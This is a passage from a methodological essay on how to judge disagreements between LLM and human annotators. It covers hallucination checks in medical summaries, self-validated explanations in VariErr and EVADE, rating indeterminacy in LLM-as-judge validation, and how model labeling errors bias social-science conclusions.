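| Agreement on "no error" | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Alpha is low partly because of the prevalence paradox, since the adjudicators found errors in most of the sections they saw. But when one medical expert judged a section free of errors, the other usually didn't. Cecil and Freedman could not tell how much of this disagreement came from slips, such as clicking the wrong button, and how much from real differences of opinion. They also had no figures for a random sample of sections, where errors would be rarer and agreement might differ.

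They repeated the exercise on MedExpert, an existing set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and mental health. Adjudicators found errors in 78% of the sections that GPT-5 flagged and MedExpert's annotators had not. Some of these errors probably fell outside what MedExpert was meant to record, such as a harmless mistake about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis. Others could have caused harm, including a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure.

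### Inferences and other gray areas

Many disputed statements are inferences. A commenter on Reiter's article about defining hallucination gives a medical example. A summary can safely add that a patient depends on insulin if the notes mention type 1 diabetes, but if they mention type 2, the same addition is a hallucination unless something else in the notes supports it. A checker has to know some medicine to tell these cases apart.

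Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, gave inferences their own category. They compared 1,190 phrases from ten hospital discharge reports, eight written by GPT-5.2 and two by doctors, with the patients' progress notes. A phrase counted as a deduction if the notes did not state it but a clinician could reasonably infer it from them. It counted as a hallucination if it was neither stated nor inferable, or if it was clearly wrong. Overall, 19.7% of phrases were deductions and 9.0% were hallucinations.

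| | Supported | Deduction | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (893 phrases) | 73.0% | 22.5% | 4.5% |
| Doctors (297 phrases) | 66.3% | 11.1% | 22.6% |

GPT-5.2's hallucination rate would be 4.5% if checkers accepted deductions and 27.0% if they required explicit support. The study does not report how well checkers agreed on these categories, although the rate depends heavily on where they drew the line between them.

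Some of the doctors' unsupported statements were probably not errors. A doctor who has treated a patient for weeks may know things that nobody wrote in the notes, so a statement with no support in the source may still be true. The high rate of 22.6% could also reflect the habits of one or two people, since it comes from only two reports by doctors.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, went further and made room for cases that annotators could not settle. They asked 11 annotators, most of them experts on hallucination, to examine summaries by ten LLMs. The annotators could label part of a summary in three ways:

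- "Unwanted" meant that it contradicted the passage, or that it was neither supported by the passage nor true.
- "Benign" meant that it was absent from the passage but backed by common knowledge or logic, so that a reader would accept it.
- "Questionable" meant that people might reasonably disagree about whether it was a hallucination at all.

Alpha was 0.748 for summaries that annotators marked either as consistent or as unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when Bao and colleagues counted benign cases as consistent, and to 0.58 when they added "questionable" as a third option. The first figure is higher because it leaves out the benign and questionable cases. In the first round, when annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. It rose considerably after they discussed their differences, as agreement usually does.

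The top-ranked model changed when benign and questionable content counted along with unwanted content. GPT-4o had the fewest summaries with unwanted content (39%), ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo (44%). With all three categories counted, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 62%, against 66% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from fourth to joint seventh because it often added information that was true but not in the passage. The models are now old, and all these rates are far higher than in ordinary use because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed.

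Gold labels for hallucination can contain the same doubtful cases. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether detectors can find the exact words that a source does not support, sets aside some apparent misses because the gold label is questionable. In some of these cases the source directly supports the marked words, and in others the words are an acceptable paraphrase or a modest inference.

### How to check disputed answers

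A source check is more trustworthy if the people doing it don't know whose answer they are judging and have to point to their evidence. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Before looking at the answers, write down what counts as the source and how to treat omissions, inferences and true statements that the source does not contain.
2. Remove anything that reveals which answers came from a model, and shuffle them.
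3. Judge each answer separately against the source, and copy out the passage that supports or contradicts it.
4. Allow the checker to accept both answers, reject both, or leave the case undecided.
5. Record how serious each error is.
6. Have at least two people check a sample independently, and report their agreement for each verdict before they discuss it.
7. Mix in a random sample of answers on which the human and the model agreed.

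Blinding the adjudicator takes some work because models often write in a recognizable style. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a plan for a study of Claude Sonnet 4.6. A team member will remove remarks such as "mean age was not available, therefore I provided median age" so that the adjudicator sees only the extracted data. The plan also classifies errors as inconsequential, minor or major. Severity matters because, as Reiter points out, wrongly reporting that a patient was vomiting is more dangerous than wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was.

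Reviewers who check disputed answers without blinding can be swayed by the verdicts they see. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for hallucinations in summaries of news articles from two existing datasets. Two of the researchers reviewed cases where the models and the original human label did not all agree. They could see the original label, both models' verdicts and the models' reasons. When the two models agreed with each other and contradicted the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from the other.

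The models may well have been right in most of these cases, since first readers do miss errors. But the reviewers had read the models' arguments and no comparable defense of the human labels. The tie-breaking rule was a bigger problem. If the reviewers still disagreed after a discussion, the final label was the majority among their own two labels, the original label and the two models' labels. When both models disagreed with the original label, one reviewer's agreement was enough to give them a majority, so any dispute the reviewers couldn't resolve was decided in the models' favor.

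Checking some of the undisputed answers is the only way to find errors that the human and the model share. The plan for the Claude Sonnet 4.6 study leaves this out, as did Long and colleagues and Atasoy and colleagues. The overall error rate of a model is

*m* = *d* × *e*_d + (1 − *d*) × *e*_c

where *d* is the share of answers in dispute, *e*_d is the model's error rate on disputed answers and *e*_c is its error rate on the rest. Checking only the disputed answers gives *e*_d and silently sets *e*_c to zero.

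Checking a modest sample of undisputed pairs can fix this. Suppose a researcher checked 200 of the 2,410 undisputed pairs from Long and colleagues and found the AI inaccurate in four, or 2%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate would be about 0.5% to 5%, or 13 to 121 further inaccuracies, and the AI's overall inaccuracy rate would be between 1.9% and 5.3%. If the researcher found no inaccuracies in the 200 pairs, the rate among undisputed pairs would probably be below 1.5%, and the overall rate below about 2.6%.

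Asking for a supporting passage exposes invented quotations, but a passage can support every word of a misleading statement. Reiter cites a basketball report that says one player led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but the wording implies that he played for the Grizzlies when he played for the other team.

Researchers also can't use the requirement to choose between two readings of the same words, such as "I suppose the doctor knows best". A checker who finds both labels supported should record both. If a second checker accepts only one, the checkers now disagree, and the transcript alone may not be enough to resolve their disagreement.

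## Does asking for reasons, or for every acceptable answer, separate errors from readings?

Asking coders for their reasons exposes some errors, because people sometimes withdraw a label when they reread the reasons they wrote for it. Asking for every acceptable answer can show that two coders who chose different labels had the same view of the text. Neither method proves that an answer is defensible, since coders also stand by bad reasons and accept labels that the codebook rules out.

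Both methods are most useful when checking the source can't settle which label is right, as with "I suppose the doctor knows best". A researcher can still ask the coders how they interpreted the sentence and whether they would accept the other label.

### Labels that their own authors withdraw

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, developed the reasons method for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The label is "entailment" if the second sentence must be true given the first, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. The method has three steps:

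1. Four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs. They could choose more than one label for a pair, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. This produced 1,933 labels with explanations.
2. At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. For each one they answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether the explanation made sense for the label.
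3. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still endorsed their own explanation.

The delay makes this a kind of retest, but the researcher learns more from it than from a second round of labels, because each judge has a specific argument to accept or reject. It is also slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which comes to roughly 20 minutes of work per sentence pair.

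Some explanations show that a label was a mistake. In one pair, the first sentence says that little effort went into converting people in Asia to Christianity despite the Jesuit presence there, and the second says that the Jesuits helped to convert them. One annotator labeled the pair "contradiction" with a sensible explanation, and also "entailment" with an explanation about a speaker who does not understand. Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the second explanation probably belonged to another pair. All four annotators rejected it, including the one who wrote it. Without the explanations, the annotator would have seemed to find two plausible readings.

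### The newspaper example

In another pair, the first sentence says that marginal costs are so low that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, which is an advertising insert. The second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. The four annotators used all three labels.

| Label | Annotator | Explanation, in short | Author still endorsed it | Others who accepted it |
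|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4 | $5 for a piece of newspaper | No | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | 1 | The text gives the lowest price, not the highest | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | 3 | The text gives no maximum price | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | 2 | The price is 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | 2 of 3 |

"Neutral" survives, and the other two labels count as errors. "Entailment" is an easy case, since nobody defended it in the second round.

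"Contradiction" is harder to judge. The annotator who chose it later withdrew it, but two of the other three thought the explanation for it made sense. The explanation is weak, because "as low as 5 or 6 cents" doesn't rule out a higher price. A better argument is that a newspaper with very low costs is unlikely to charge a hundred times its lowest price. Annotators in this task often have to decide how much common sense to apply, and someone who applies a lot might reasonably choose "contradiction". The method tests only the reasons people wrote down, so a defensible label can fail because the annotator argued for it badly.

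### Why agreement rose

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried a second filter, peer validation, which keeps an explanation if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. They measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit when two people's sets of labels overlap.

| | Explanations kept | Different labels per sentence pair | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before validation | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
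| After self-validation | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| After peer validation | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Removing unpopular labels raises agreement whether or not they are errors, so the rise in alpha does not prove that the filters removed errors. In the newspaper example, the four annotators form six pairs, and only one pair agreed at first. After self-validation, only the two "neutral" labels remain, so agreement is perfect.

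Peer validation is especially prone to removing defensible minority readings. Suppose a text has two defensible readings, three annotators choose one, and the fourth chooses the other. Half of the six pairs of annotators agree. If the three reject the fourth annotator's explanation, the filter deletes that reading and all the remaining annotators agree, though nobody made a mistake.

According to Weber-Genzel and colleagues, the validation process shows how often differences that look like legitimate variation include errors. Their headline figure is that annotators found errors in their own work on 188 of the 500 sentence pairs (37.6%). That figure seems to count every pair on which someone did not endorse one of their own explanations. The stricter rule counts a label as an error only if everyone who chose it abandoned it. Under that rule, the number of distinct labels fell from 878 to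 749, a loss of 129, so at most 129 sentence pairs (26%) contained an error. Both shares are probably higher than they would be in ordinary data, because the researchers drew the pairs from items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

The strict rule also favors popular labels. Annotators did not endorse about 11% of their own explanations. If this happened at random, a label that only one person chose would have an 11% chance of counting as an error, while a label that three people chose would have a chance below 0.2%, because all three would have to not endorse their own explanations for it.

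### Corrected or talked out of it?

A person who withdraws a label may have noticed a mistake or given up a sound reading after seeing that everyone else disagreed. The annotators worked alone and the explanations were anonymous, which should have reduced the social pressure. But each annotator saw all the explanations for a sentence pair together, and three arguments for one label can make a lone argument for another look weaker than it is.

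The counts for "neutral" suggest that this may matter. Annotators did not endorse 61 of their own explanations for that label, but the published totals imply that 35 of these were accepted by at least two of the other three annotators. Some of the writers may have spotted a flaw that their colleagues missed, and others may have answered "I don't know" instead of "no". Still, a label that its writer abandons and most colleagues accept is a doubtful example of an error. The evidence of error is stronger for "entailment" and "contradiction", because peers also rejected most of the explanations that their writers gave up.

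Annotators could also be stubborn, standing by 92 "neutral" explanations that most of their peers rejected. If peers had decided which labels were errors, the total would have been 236 instead of 129.

A small change to the procedure would help separate correction from persuasion. In the second round, annotators could judge their own explanations before seeing anyone else's. Withdrawals at that point would mostly correct slips. Any made after reading the others' explanations would need closer examination, and annotators could say which argument changed their minds.

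### People who stand by a mistake

Self-validation can't catch an error that its author still believes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyze the VariErr data with a model that makes the difficulty clear. When annotator *i* labels item *j* on occasion *t*, the simplest version of the model is

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ is error from the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the annotator's stable tendency to err, and σᵢⱼₜ is error from temporary circumstances such as tiredness. They found evidence of all three kinds of error in the VariErr labels.

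In this version, everyone shares one true label. A second version allows the true label to differ between annotators, as it might for a question about what is offensive. A person who keeps giving an unusual answer is wrong every time under the first version but makes no error under the second. Chew and colleagues offer a way to judge which version better suits a given task.

VariErr's error rule fits the second version, since it checks annotators only against their own later judgment. That is too lenient for some tasks. Chew and colleagues imagine an annotator without medical expertise who twice labels the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures as false, though it is true. Asked for a reason, this person might write that vitamin D has nothing to do with bones, and still endorse that reason a month later. The same problem arises in coding with a codebook, where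 a coder's sincere and settled view doesn't make a label defensible if the written rules exclude that label.

The opposite assumption, that unusual labels are mistakes, does even worse. A hundred crowd workers had labeled the same sentence pairs for an earlier project, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the VariErr labels by how few of those workers had chosen them. Only 35 of the 100 lowest-ranked labels were errors by the self-validation rule. Ranking labels by how rarely the other annotators accepted their explanations did somewhat better, with 47 errors among the lowest 100. In both rankings, the annotators who gave these labels still defended over half of them. Some of those annotators were surely wrong, but we can't tell which ones from how few people agreed with them or how confident they were.

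### Where a reason locates the disagreement

A reason can show what the coders disagree about even when it can't prove who is right. In their earlier comparison of explanations, Hong and colleagues also found annotators who chose different labels for similar reasons, so coders who disagree about a label can still agree about what the text means.

For example, two coders may label that sentence differently but both write that the patient sounds slightly reluctant, so the researcher needs to clarify the threshold for distrust. If one of them had written that the patient sounds grateful, they would disagree about what the patient meant.

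The same comparison works between a person and a model, but it matters when each gives the reason. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked for explanations along with the labels because an explanation given afterwards may not be the real reason for the choice. This is a serious concern with LLMs, which can write a fluent defense of almost any label.

### Models that can explain every label

Zuo, Plank and Peng (2026), in *EVADE*, used LLMs for both steps of the VariErr method. They gave four open models from the Llama and Qwen families the same 500 sentence pairs and asked for every distinct explanation that would support each of the three labels. They allowed a model to decline if it could not reasonably justify a label.

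The models hardly ever declined to explain a label. The human annotators had explained 878 of the 1,500 possible combinations of a sentence pair and a label, or 1.76 labels per pair. Three of the models explained practically all 1,500, and the fourth, Qwen2.5 7B, explained 2.87 labels per pair. If an explanation were enough to make a label defensible, nearly every label would be defensible for nearly every pair, and almost nothing would count as an error.

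The request probably explains much of this, since the researchers asked the models to support every label, while the human annotators only had to explain labels they had chosen. But a researcher who asks a model to defend a disputed code is making the same request. All four models are now old, and newer ones may decline more often. A researcher can check this by asking a model to defend the human's label as well as its own. If the two defenses are equally good, the model's defense of its own label is no reason to prefer that label.

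In the second step, each model scored its own explanations from 0 to 1 for how well they supported the label. A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold. Zuo and colleagues had the models score each explanation alone, then alongside the same model's other explanations for the sentence pair, and finally alongside the explanations of all four models. The table gives the average scores.

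| Model | Each explanation alone | With the model's other explanations | With all four models' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Every model gave the same explanations lower scores after it was shown the alternatives. With a threshold of 0.6, the average explanation from Llama 3.1 8B would pass when scored alone but fail once the alternatives were shown. The alternatives may have helped the models detect weak arguments, or they may have lowered the scores regardless of quality. People might react similarly, which is another reason to record their judgments before and after they see other explanations.

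As the filtering threshold rose to about 0.8, the mix of the models' surviving labels generally moved closer to the mix that the 100 crowd workers had chosen, but beyond that it moved away again. When Zuo and colleagues trained classifiers on the filtered data, removing the errors that LLMs had found improved the results more than removing the errors that people had found.

This result is useful for predicting how a crowd will label a sentence, but it is weaker evidence that the LLMs found the real errors. The standard was how often crowd workers chose each label, so deleting a rare but sound reading improves a filter's score, and deleting a popular mistake lowers it.

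### Coders who would accept either answer

VariErr and EVADE both examine the labels that coders gave. But a coder may have considered two labels reasonable and entered only one because the form didn't allow more. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects comparisons between people and LLM judges, which are models that rate the outputs of other AI systems.

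They distinguish a rater's response set, every answer the rater considers reasonable, from the forced choice, the single answer the rater gives when only one is allowed. A yes/no question has three possible response sets: only "yes", only "no", and both. A rater who accepts both must still pick one in a forced choice, and people and models may pick differently.

Suppose many people and many runs of a model judge whether a patient who says "I suppose the doctor knows best" is expressing distrust. In each group, 20% accept only "yes", 20% accept only "no" and 60% accept both. When people who accept both have to choose, they answer "yes" 90% of the time, perhaps because they don't want to miss a case. Model runs that accept both answer "no" 90% of the time, perhaps because the patient never states a doubt outright.

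| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | "Yes" under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 74% |
| Model | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 26% |

The people and the model have identical views of the sentence, yet the people answer "yes" 74% of the time and the model only 26%. An evaluator who uses the people's majority answer, "yes", as the gold label will record the model's answer as "no" and count it as an error.

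Individual comparisons look just as bad. A randomly chosen person and a randomly chosen run of the model give different answers about 62% of the time, compared with 38% for two people. But the person and the model truly conflict only 8% of the time, when one accepts only "yes" and the other only "no". Adding more raters would make the 74% and 26% more precise but would not bring them closer together.

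Raters make mistakes too, and Guerdan and colleagues extend their model to include them. The full chain can be written as

*O* = *F* × *E* × θ

where θ gives the share of raters whose considered view is each response set. *E* is a table of error probabilities, such as the chance that someone who would accept only "no" misreads the sentence and accepts only "yes". *F* is a table of how raters turn a response set into a single choice, and *O* gives the resulting shares of "yes" and "no".

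In the example, suppose a tenth of the people who would accept only "no" make that mistake. The share of people who answer "yes" then rises by two percentage points, from 74% to 76%, while the difference in how people and the model break ties accounts for a gap of 48 points.

### What forced choices can't reveal

An evaluator who has only the forced choices can't work backwards to the response sets. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that there is a separate option for every response set. A yes/no question is not, because raters who accept both answers have no option of their own. All three groups in this table would answer "yes" 74% of the time:

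| Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | "Yes" when both seem reasonable | Would accept "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 26% | 0% | – | 26% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 48% | 0% | 52% | 50% | 52% |

People in the first group have split into camps that reject each other's answer, while everyone in the last group would accept "yes". A model that answers "no" contradicts three quarters of the first group but only a fifth of the second.

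The simplest remedy is to add a third option, "maybe", and tell coders to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Each response set then has its own option, and coders don't have to break ties. This gets harder with more categories. Three labels allow seven response sets and nine allow 511, so with a longer codebook it is more practical to let coders tick every label that could apply.

Researchers who already have forced choices can ask some of the raters to answer again in the other format. For a yes/no question they need one extra number, the probability β that a rater who chose "no" would also have accepted "yes". Then

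share who accept "yes" = share who chose "yes" + β × share who chose "no"

In the example, 26% of people chose "no", including 6% who accepted both answers, so β is 6/26, or 0.23. For the model, β is 54/74, or 0.73. Both calculations give the right answer, that 80% accept "yes". Guerdan and colleagues found that 100 items rated in both formats were enough to do almost as well as knowing the correct values.

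The correction assumes that raters break ties similarly throughout the task. A coder who answers "yes" to possible irony and "no" to slight reluctance would need a different β for each, and a single average β could be wrong for both.

### How much difference does it make?

Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. For each task, they chose the best LLM judge twice, once by its agreement with people's forced choices and once by how well its response sets matched people's. They then checked how well the chosen judges performed in practical uses, such as deciding which outputs to block.

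In the published version, which covers nine commercial LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues report that judges chosen by standard validation performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The models also differed a good deal in how they broke ties, so the problem can distort rankings of models as well as comparisons between models and people.

The 31% is the largest gap the researchers found, and it depends on an assumption about the human raters. They asked the models both kinds of question, running each model ten times per item, but the existing datasets contained only forced choices from people. The researchers therefore assumed various values of β for the human raters, guided by the range they had measured in the models, and calculated the resulting response sets. The experiments show how badly forced choices could mislead an evaluator if people break ties in these ways.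 To learn how often this happens, someone would have to collect response sets from people.

People may not volunteer every answer they would accept. VariErr's annotators could choose several labels for a sentence pair, but they seldom did. Four annotators each judged 500 pairs, for a total of 2,000 judgments, and they answered "I don't know" 331 times. They therefore gave a label in at least 1,669 judgments. Since they wrote only 1,933 explanations in all, they can have offered more than one in at most 264 judgments. In the newspaper example, annotator 3 chose only "neutral" but later accepted the explanation for "contradiction" as well. A "tick all that apply" form would have recorded this person as accepting only "neutral".

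Asking about each label separately ("Could 'distrust' apply? Could 'no distrust' apply?") should bring out more of these answers, but it may also bring out too many. The models in *EVADE* accepted the most explanations when they judged each one by itself, and a coder who considers one label at a time may also accept a label that would look poor next to a better one.

### Accepting an answer that the codebook rules out

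A response set contains every answer a rater considers reasonable, but the rater may be wrong. Suppose a patient says, "That pharmacy always gets my tablets wrong." Under the codebook for distrust of doctors, the only defensible label is "not applicable", because the passage mentions no doctor. If 60% of coders would also accept "distrust", the response sets will make the passage look ambiguous even though the codebook settles it. A model that answers "distrust" has made the same mistake as those coders.

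Raters can also err in the other direction, by leaving out a label that the text supports.

Accepting too many answers is the greater worry with models. A model that accepts every answer will never conflict outright with a human coder, so an evaluator who looks only for conflicts will give it a perfect score. Guerdan and colleagues avoid this by comparing how often people and models accept each answer. If people accept only "yes" for a clear case of distrust, a model that also accepts "no" scores worse.

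An evaluator can also measure the problem by adding passages for which the codebook plainly allows only one label. If a coder accepts a defensible label with probability *s* and an indefensible one with probability *f*, then the coder's acceptance of a disputed label should raise the odds that it is defensible by a factor of *s*/*f*.

Suppose a label is equally likely to be defensible or indefensible, and two coders each accept 95% of defensible labels. If the first coder accepts only 5% of indefensible labels, her acceptance multiplies the odds that a label is defensible by 19, raising the probability to 95%. If the second accepts 60% of indefensible labels, his acceptance multiplies the odds by about 1.6, raising the probability only to 61%. These figures optimistically assume that coders are no easier to fool on disputed passages than on clear ones.

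## How do unexplained disagreements affect research conclusions?

A study can have a high kappa and still report a nonexistent difference between two groups if the model makes more errors on one group than on the other.

Suppose a researcher uses a model to code equal numbers of passages from patients at two hospitals for distrust of doctors. The true rate is 30% at both. The model finds every case, but it also wrongly answers "yes" for 5% of the other passages at the first hospital and 15% at the second, perhaps because patients there say "I suppose" more often.

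| | First hospital | Second hospital | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of distrust | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| False "yes" labels | 0.05 × 70% = 3.5% | 0.15 × 70% = 10.5% | 7% |
| Rate according to the model | 33.5% | 40.5% | 37% |
| Agreement with a perfect coder | 96.5% | 89.5% | 93% |
| Kappa | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The overall kappa of 0.84 would satisfy most researchers, yet the model's labels show a false gap of seven percentage points between the hospitals. With 1,000 passages from each, an ordinary significance test would give a p-value of about 0.001, and adding passages would tend to lower it further.

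If the model had mislabeled 10% of the negative passages at both hospitals, the overall agreement and kappa would be the same. But the model would label 37% of passages at each hospital as expressing distrust, so there would be no gap between the hospitals.

Calculating kappa separately for each hospital reveals the problem here, but not always. Suppose the model misses distrust in seven of every 100 passages at the first hospital and wrongly finds it in seven of every 100 at the second. The kappas are then 0.82 and 0.84, and the false gap is 14 points. A better check is to compare the net error at each hospital, which is the share of false "yes" labels minus the share of false "no" labels:

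reported gap = true gap + (net error at second hospital − net error at first)

All this assumes that each passage has one right label. If the codebook allows the model's reading of "I suppose", the seven-point gap comes from choosing that reading, not from a mistake. A researcher who chose the other reading would find no gap.

Random errors, by contrast, usually make real differences look smaller. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by simulating 10,000 patient records for a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more side effects than an old one. The true effect was 1.0 on a log-odds scale.

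| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabels a random 15% of records | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug and 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug and 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the true effect.

### Interviews with Rohingya refugees

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) found errors of this kind in real interviews. The study used 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 2 apply 19 of the same codes, using detailed instructions and four worked examples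 for each.

They then tested whether each model's errors were related to the speaker's characteristics, such as refugee status, sex, education and income, and found that they were for many of the codes. For comparison, they trained small classifiers on the sociologists' labels. These classifiers' errors were related to the speaker's characteristics for only one of 19 codes, which is about what chance would produce at the usual 5% significance level.

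The errors changed some of the findings. The sociologists' labels showed that refugees were significantly more likely than hosts to have low educational ambitions for their child, while GPT-3.5's labels showed a small difference in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5's labels also showed significantly more low ambitions when the eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists' labels did not. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while GPT-3.5 found them about three times as often.

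GPT-3.5 matched the sociologists on 91% of labels, but most codes were rare, so high agreement was easy to reach. Its average F1 score was 0.41, compared with 0.54 for the small classifiers.

The classifiers had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from the sociologists' labels and could pick up the team's own interpretations, including any that another team would dispute. Some of the researchers had also developed the classifier method. The models read machine translations into English, and the refugees' Rohingya had already been translated into Bengali, which may have caused some of the errors related to refugee status. All three models are now very old. The journal version (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2025) also covers Llama 3 and reaches the same conclusion.

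### Thirty-seven coding tasks

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often changing the coder leads to a different conclusion. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets and had 18 models label the texts, using at least five prompts per task. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, so most date from 2024 or early 2025.

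They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if it differed from the one from human labels in statistical significance or, when both were significant, in direction.

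Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest about 50%. Each figure is the average of two error rates. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none 32% of the time and one in the opposite direction 4% of the time. Random labels scored 53% on the same measure.

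Accurate labeling made correct conclusions more likely but did not guarantee them. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

The 31% probably overstates how often the substance of a finding would change. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, the estimates may be almost identical, but Baumann and colleagues count the conclusion as wrong. The false positive rate approached 70% for hypotheses whose p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05. But errors were still common further from the threshold, and a reversed effect is serious at any p-value.

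Defensible readings probably explain only some of the wrong conclusions, because the researchers removed texts on which human annotators disagreed. But more than a dozen of the tasks had only one human label per text, so nobody could tell which of those texts were ambiguous. Removing disputed texts also weakens the finding that human agreement doesn't predict how often models reach wrong conclusions, because it left alpha with little variation. Alpha was exactly 1 for most of the tasks where the researchers could calculate it.

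A dishonest researcher also has a lot of freedom to choose a model and prompt that give the desired result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Using only the seven best models reduced this to 70%. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing models and prompts before the analysis and reporting every combination tried.

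### Do newer models still change the results?

Later studies suggest that they do, although none of the following repeats the full test with the strongest current models. Yang and Wang re-ran two published studies with eight open models, including Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. One study was a trial of a reading program with 5,494 young pupils. When trained people scored the pupils' essays, the program's estimated effect was 0.44. With the models' scores, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The estimate closest to the human one came from Gemma 3 27B, even though its scores correlated less well with the human scores (0.65) than the best model's did (0.73).

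The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. The original labels, from crowd workers, showed that it does. Labels from the gpt-oss models gave the same result, but those from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the opposite. The labels from Gemma 3 27B and the larger gpt-oss model differed on half of the news items. Deciding whether a report credits an official often takes interpretation, so some of these differences may reflect defensible readings.

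Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested 20 models, including several released in 2026, on two tasks where the right overall answer was known. In one, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the later day should win about half the time. Some prompts and settings gave false results, but in about 73% of cases the false result disappeared when the researchers switched to the next model released. They therefore suggest committing to a method in advance, then running it on the next model to be released.

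For the food diaries, the 73% is weaker evidence than it seems. A false result meant choosing the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, which random guessing would produce about 31% of the time. So if the models had been guessing, about 69% of false results would still have disappeared with the next model.

Researchers also don't know how much their conclusions would change if they replaced one team of human coders with another. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, criticize an earlier study for comparing several models with a single pool of crowd workers. A fair comparison would use several models and several human teams. The same criticism applies to Baumann and colleagues and to Yang and Wang, who both measured models against one set of human labels.

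### Correcting the model with a human sample

If a researcher trusts the human labels, a random sample of them can correct the model's. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the model's average over many texts and adjusts it by the average difference between human and model on the sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general formula, which in words is:

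estimate = λ × (average model label on texts without human labels) + average of (human label − λ × model label) on the sample

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, even if the model is badly biased.

Suppose the model codes 10,000 passages from each hospital, and both the model and a perfect human coder code another 500 from each, chosen at random. With λ = 1, the expected results are:

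| Labels used | Estimated gap between hospitals | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 7 points | ±1.3 |
| Human only | 0 points | ±5.7 |
| Both, with the correction | 0 points | ±3.4 |

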